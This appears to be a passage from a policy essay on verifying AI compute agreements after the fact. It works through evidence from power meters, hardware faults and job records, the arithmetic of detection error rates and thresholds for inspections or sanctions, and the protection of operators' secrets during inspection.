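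An honest operator may fail this test because it deleted its customers' conversations to protect their privacy. Invoices and request counts would still support its account, but the inspector could not use them to rerun the work. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes receipts that hardware could issue for each workload as it runs. An operator could later combine a month's receipts into a statement that, for instance, a set of chips did no AI work during that month. These receipts would solve the privacy problem for future periods, but today's accelerators don't issue them.

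The arithmetic can also miss hidden work when the inspector infers the type of work from measurements. Baker and colleagues give an example with two servers. According to the measurements, the first could have done either 100 units of work A or 200 of work B, and the second either 200 of A or 100 of B. The operator declares 100 units of A on the first server and 100 of B on the second. It actually did 200 of B on the first and 200 of A on the second, so it can produce all the declared results and still hide 200 units of work. To prevent this, the inspector could require the operator to declare each job on a server that does it efficiently.

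### The example run under both claims

The next table is for a case in which the operator of the example run is a company that controls only its own site and deleted its job records, network database and checkpoints before the inspection. In this case, the outside parties kept their records and an engineer is willing to talk.

| Step | Evidence | Effect on the idle claim | Effect on the inference claim |
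|---|---|---|---|
| Outside copies | the utility measured 181 GWh | refuted; accelerators busy, dates known | none |
| Outside copies compared | 20 hardware faults reported to the supplier all match drops in the utility's readings | none needed | probably refuted; the work was training |
| Readings lost at a restart | the switches' totals, if nobody has reset them | further support for busy | some support for training, without dates |
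| Random sample of machines | driver hours, daily totals in the drives' logs | further support for busy and dates | none |
| Comparison with the declaration | request records cover 30 million of 108 million chip-hours | none needed | fails for the other 78 million |
| Interviews | an engineer's notes give the model's size and iteration count | none needed | one run above the limit, if another record supports the notes |

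The idle claim fails on the first day. The inspector then knows that the accelerators were busy and when, but she has no proof of training. The operator would probably switch to the inference claim. That switch counts against the operator, though an honest mistake in the declaration could also explain it.

The inference claim is harder to refute. The matching faults and the missing requests are good evidence against it, and together they could persuade most people that the cluster spent much of the quarter training. The inspector still couldn't establish the size of the run. The 78 million unexplained chip-hours come to about 1.1×10^26 FLOP at 40% utilization, but only 0.97×10^26 at 35%. The operator could also say that it trained nine models one after another for ten days each. The matching faults don't refute this, because they show only that one job occupied the whole cluster at a time.

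The engineer's notes would settle both points if they are genuine, because the inspector could calculate the run's total compute from the model's size, the iteration count and the tokens per iteration. The operator could say that the engineer has a grudge and made the numbers up. The inspector would then look for a second source, such as a version of the training settings on an outside code-hosting service. If she finds neither notes nor settings, she can report a large amount of undeclared training in the prohibited period, but not that a single run exceeded 10^26 FLOP.

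### From evidence to a probability

Even an accurate test can leave a lot of doubt when violations are rare. Suppose that 1% of sites hide a run, and that a test catches 87% of hidden runs and wrongly flags 0.1% of honest sites. Kimpson and colleagues got roughly these detection and false-alarm rates in simulations of a facility power meter over one day, against the most effective disguise they found.

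Among 10,000 sites, 100 would hide a run and the test would flag 87 of them. It would also flag about 10 of the 9,900 honest sites. A flagged site therefore has a probability of 87 ÷ 97, or about 90%, of hiding a run. The same calculation can be written with odds:

odds after the test = odds before × (chance of a flag if guilty ÷ chance of a flag if honest)

Here the odds before a flag are 1 to 99 and the ratio is 870, so the odds after a flag are about 8.8 to 1, a probability of about 90%. The starting figure of 1% is a guess. If only 0.1% of sites hide a run, the probability after a flag falls to 47%.

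#### Error rates from simulations

The false-alarm rate matters more than it might seem, because almost all sites are honest. Kimpson and colleagues designed their test for a rate of 0.1%. In 2,000 simulated honest days, it gave three false alarms, a rate of 0.15% (with a statistical uncertainty range of 0.05% to 0.44%).

| False-alarm rate | Probability that a flagged site hides a run |
|---|---|
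| 0.1% | 90% |
| 0.15% | 85% |
| 0.44% | 67% |
| 2% | 31% |

The last row could be the most realistic. Regular batch inference can trigger the test, and if it did so at one honest site in 50, the false-positive rate would already be 2%.

In 25 of the 200 disguised runs behind the 87% figure, the evidence did not build up over time, so watching for longer would not have helped. An inspector who arrives after the run will seldom have readings detailed enough for this test. She may have other traces, such as gaps in job records or matching hardware faults, but for most of these, nobody has measured how often they occur at honest sites.

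#### Traces with a common cause

Suppose an inspector puts the odds that a site is guilty at 1:99, then finds three traces, each ten times as likely at a guilty site as at an honest one. If the traces are independent, the odds rise to 1,000:99, a probability of 91%. If all three have the same cause, the second and third add no evidence, and the probability is 9%.

An inspector in a data center can easily mistake several effects of one event for independent evidence. A failed transformer, for example, would lower the readings on the utility's meter and the rack meters and cool the water loop, just as a paused run would. Together, these traces help show that the power drop was real, but not why it happened. To find the cause, the inspector needs evidence that arises in another way, such as a canceled job or an engineer's account of the decision to stop.

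#### Many tests

If inspectors test 100 honest sites every day for 90 days, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% will produce about nine false alarms in 9,000 tests. An isolated alarm is therefore much weaker evidence when there was no earlier reason to suspect the site.

The figure of nine false alarms applies if the test restarts each day. Kimpson and colleagues' method can run continuously instead. It compares each five-minute period with 5,000 honest ones and calculates p, roughly the share of them that look at least as much like training. It then multiplies the periods' values of 1 ÷ (2√p) and raises an alarm when the product exceeds 1,000. Two periods that look more like training than all 5,000 honest ones would be enough, because each multiplies the product by about 35. The chance of a false alarm stays near 0.1% per site however long the test runs, so 100 honest sites would produce about 0.1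 false alarms in total instead of nine.

The drawback is that runs that start late take longer to detect. During honest work, the product shrinks by about 18% in a typical period, and the evidence from a new run has to offset that decline. After 60 honest days, an undisguised run would take about three days to trigger the alarm, even if every period looked as suspicious as possible. A disguised run might take far longer.

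An inspector can make the same mistake inside a single data center. If she examines 20 unrelated records, and each has a 5% chance of looking odd for innocent reasons, she has a 64% chance of finding at least one that does. She should write down what each claim predicts before she opens the records, and also report the comparisons that turned up nothing.

### How sure does she have to be?

Baker and colleagues mention 90% as a confidence level that a verifier might accept. An inspectorate that acted at exactly 90% would be wrong in one case out of ten. That is tolerable for a decision to ask more questions, but not for one to impose sanctions. A standard rule from decision theory makes the difference explicit. If F is the harm from acting against an innocent operator and M is the harm from letting a guilty one go, acting is worthwhile when

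probability of guilt > F ÷ (F + M).

If a false accusation does nine times as much harm as a missed violation, the threshold for an accusation is a 90% probability that a violation occurred. The threshold for a visit is about 1% if an unnecessary visit does a hundredth as much harm as a missed violation.

Governments will disagree about F and M. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recalls that in the 1963 talks on a complete nuclear test ban, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Seismologists could not always tell an explosion from an earthquake, but each government based its number on a political judgment about how much doubt it could accept, not on seismology. Daley expects the same argument over AI agreements, and warns that opponents could present every imaginable evasion as proof that an agreement is unverifiable.

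#### When the evidence is ambiguous

Between doing nothing and accusing an operator, Baker and colleagues list several steps of increasing severity:

1. The inspector asks for clarification, ideally through a permanent commission of experts from all parties.
2. She investigates the doubtful site more closely, with larger samples and more interviews.
3. She asks for access that the agreement would not normally allow, such as reading some of the operator's code.
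4. She demands that the operator turn off some or all of its clusters during the investigation.
5. The parties impose part of a penalty, so that nobody can profit from a series of small, ambiguous violations.

Turning off a cluster makes more sense when a run may still be going on. If the run has ended, a shutdown would add expense without producing evidence, and closer investigation is more useful, provided the traces still exist.

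Someone also has to be willing to call for an inspection. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that states have avoided requesting challenge inspections when the suspect had a powerful ally. The researchers propose that certain anomalies in computing data trigger an inspection automatically, without any government having to make an accusation. Given the false-alarm figures above, such a trigger would send inspectors to honest sites fairly often, so its designers would have to keep the visits cheap and routine.

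If the operator rents its accelerators to customers, the inspector may be able to prove that a run took place without knowing who is responsible. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring cloud companies to report violations they could reasonably detect. A company that reported a customer's run before the inspection would then have a much better defense than one that said nothing.

### Protecting secrets and customers

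Much of the evidence in the example is dates, quantities and serial numbers, which are less sensitive than the model or its training data. Inspectors can examine many of these records without taking copies away. Baker and colleagues cite the IAEA's practice of reading device logs on site while the facility's owner watches.

The two sides could check the requests, settings and checkpoints on a computer that both have secured. The operator loads its data, the inspector loads her test, and the computer releases only the result. A yes-or-no answer reveals almost nothing else, but Baker and colleagues warn that even a few kilobytes of output could give away an algorithm or some customer data. The inspector could also check the inference claim this way, by rerunning sampled customer requests without reading anyone's conversations, although the operator would still need a legal basis for using the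 requests.

Records that look harmless can also reveal secrets when combined. As Daley explains, a series of computing totals may show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and a record of outages may show how reliable a country's computing is. Future AI systems may extract more from stored data than today's can. He therefore wants inspection channels that let the operator check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. He is not sure this is possible against a capable state. If operators share less because they fear spying, inspectors have more doubts and ask for more access, which makes operators fear spying more.

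An operator can also use confidentiality as an excuse. Refusing to let the inspector test a checkpoint on a secured computer is more suspicious than refusing to give her the file itself. Baker and colleagues would let an agreement treat refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself.

### Grounds for inspection or proof of a violation?

The main argument for using traces only as grounds for closer inspection is that their error rates are unknown. Honest companies also lose records, run batch jobs and replace hardware, and an investigation gives them a chance to explain. An early false accusation could also destroy support for the agreement, especially if the company later proved that it had been serving customers all along.

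Closer inspection may find nothing more once a run is over. If traces could never prove a violation, an operator could avoid a finding by destroying its checkpoints and job records. Delay also helps the violator. Daley points out that an agreement that detects a run only after somebody has trained and copied the model provides information but no warning. When records from a utility, a supplier and a former employee agree, and none of them could easily have influenced the others, an inspector who also required the deleted checkpoint would reward the operator for deleting it.

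Traces can be conclusive evidence that a declaration was false, because idle machines could not have used 181 GWh, but they are much weaker evidence that one run exceeded 10^26 FLOP. An agreement could therefore make a materially false declaration a violation that outside records can prove, while treating the same records as grounds for investigating the run itself. The penalty for the false declaration would have to be close to the penalty for the run. Otherwise, an operator that had finished its model might readily admit to the false declaration to avoid the larger penalty.
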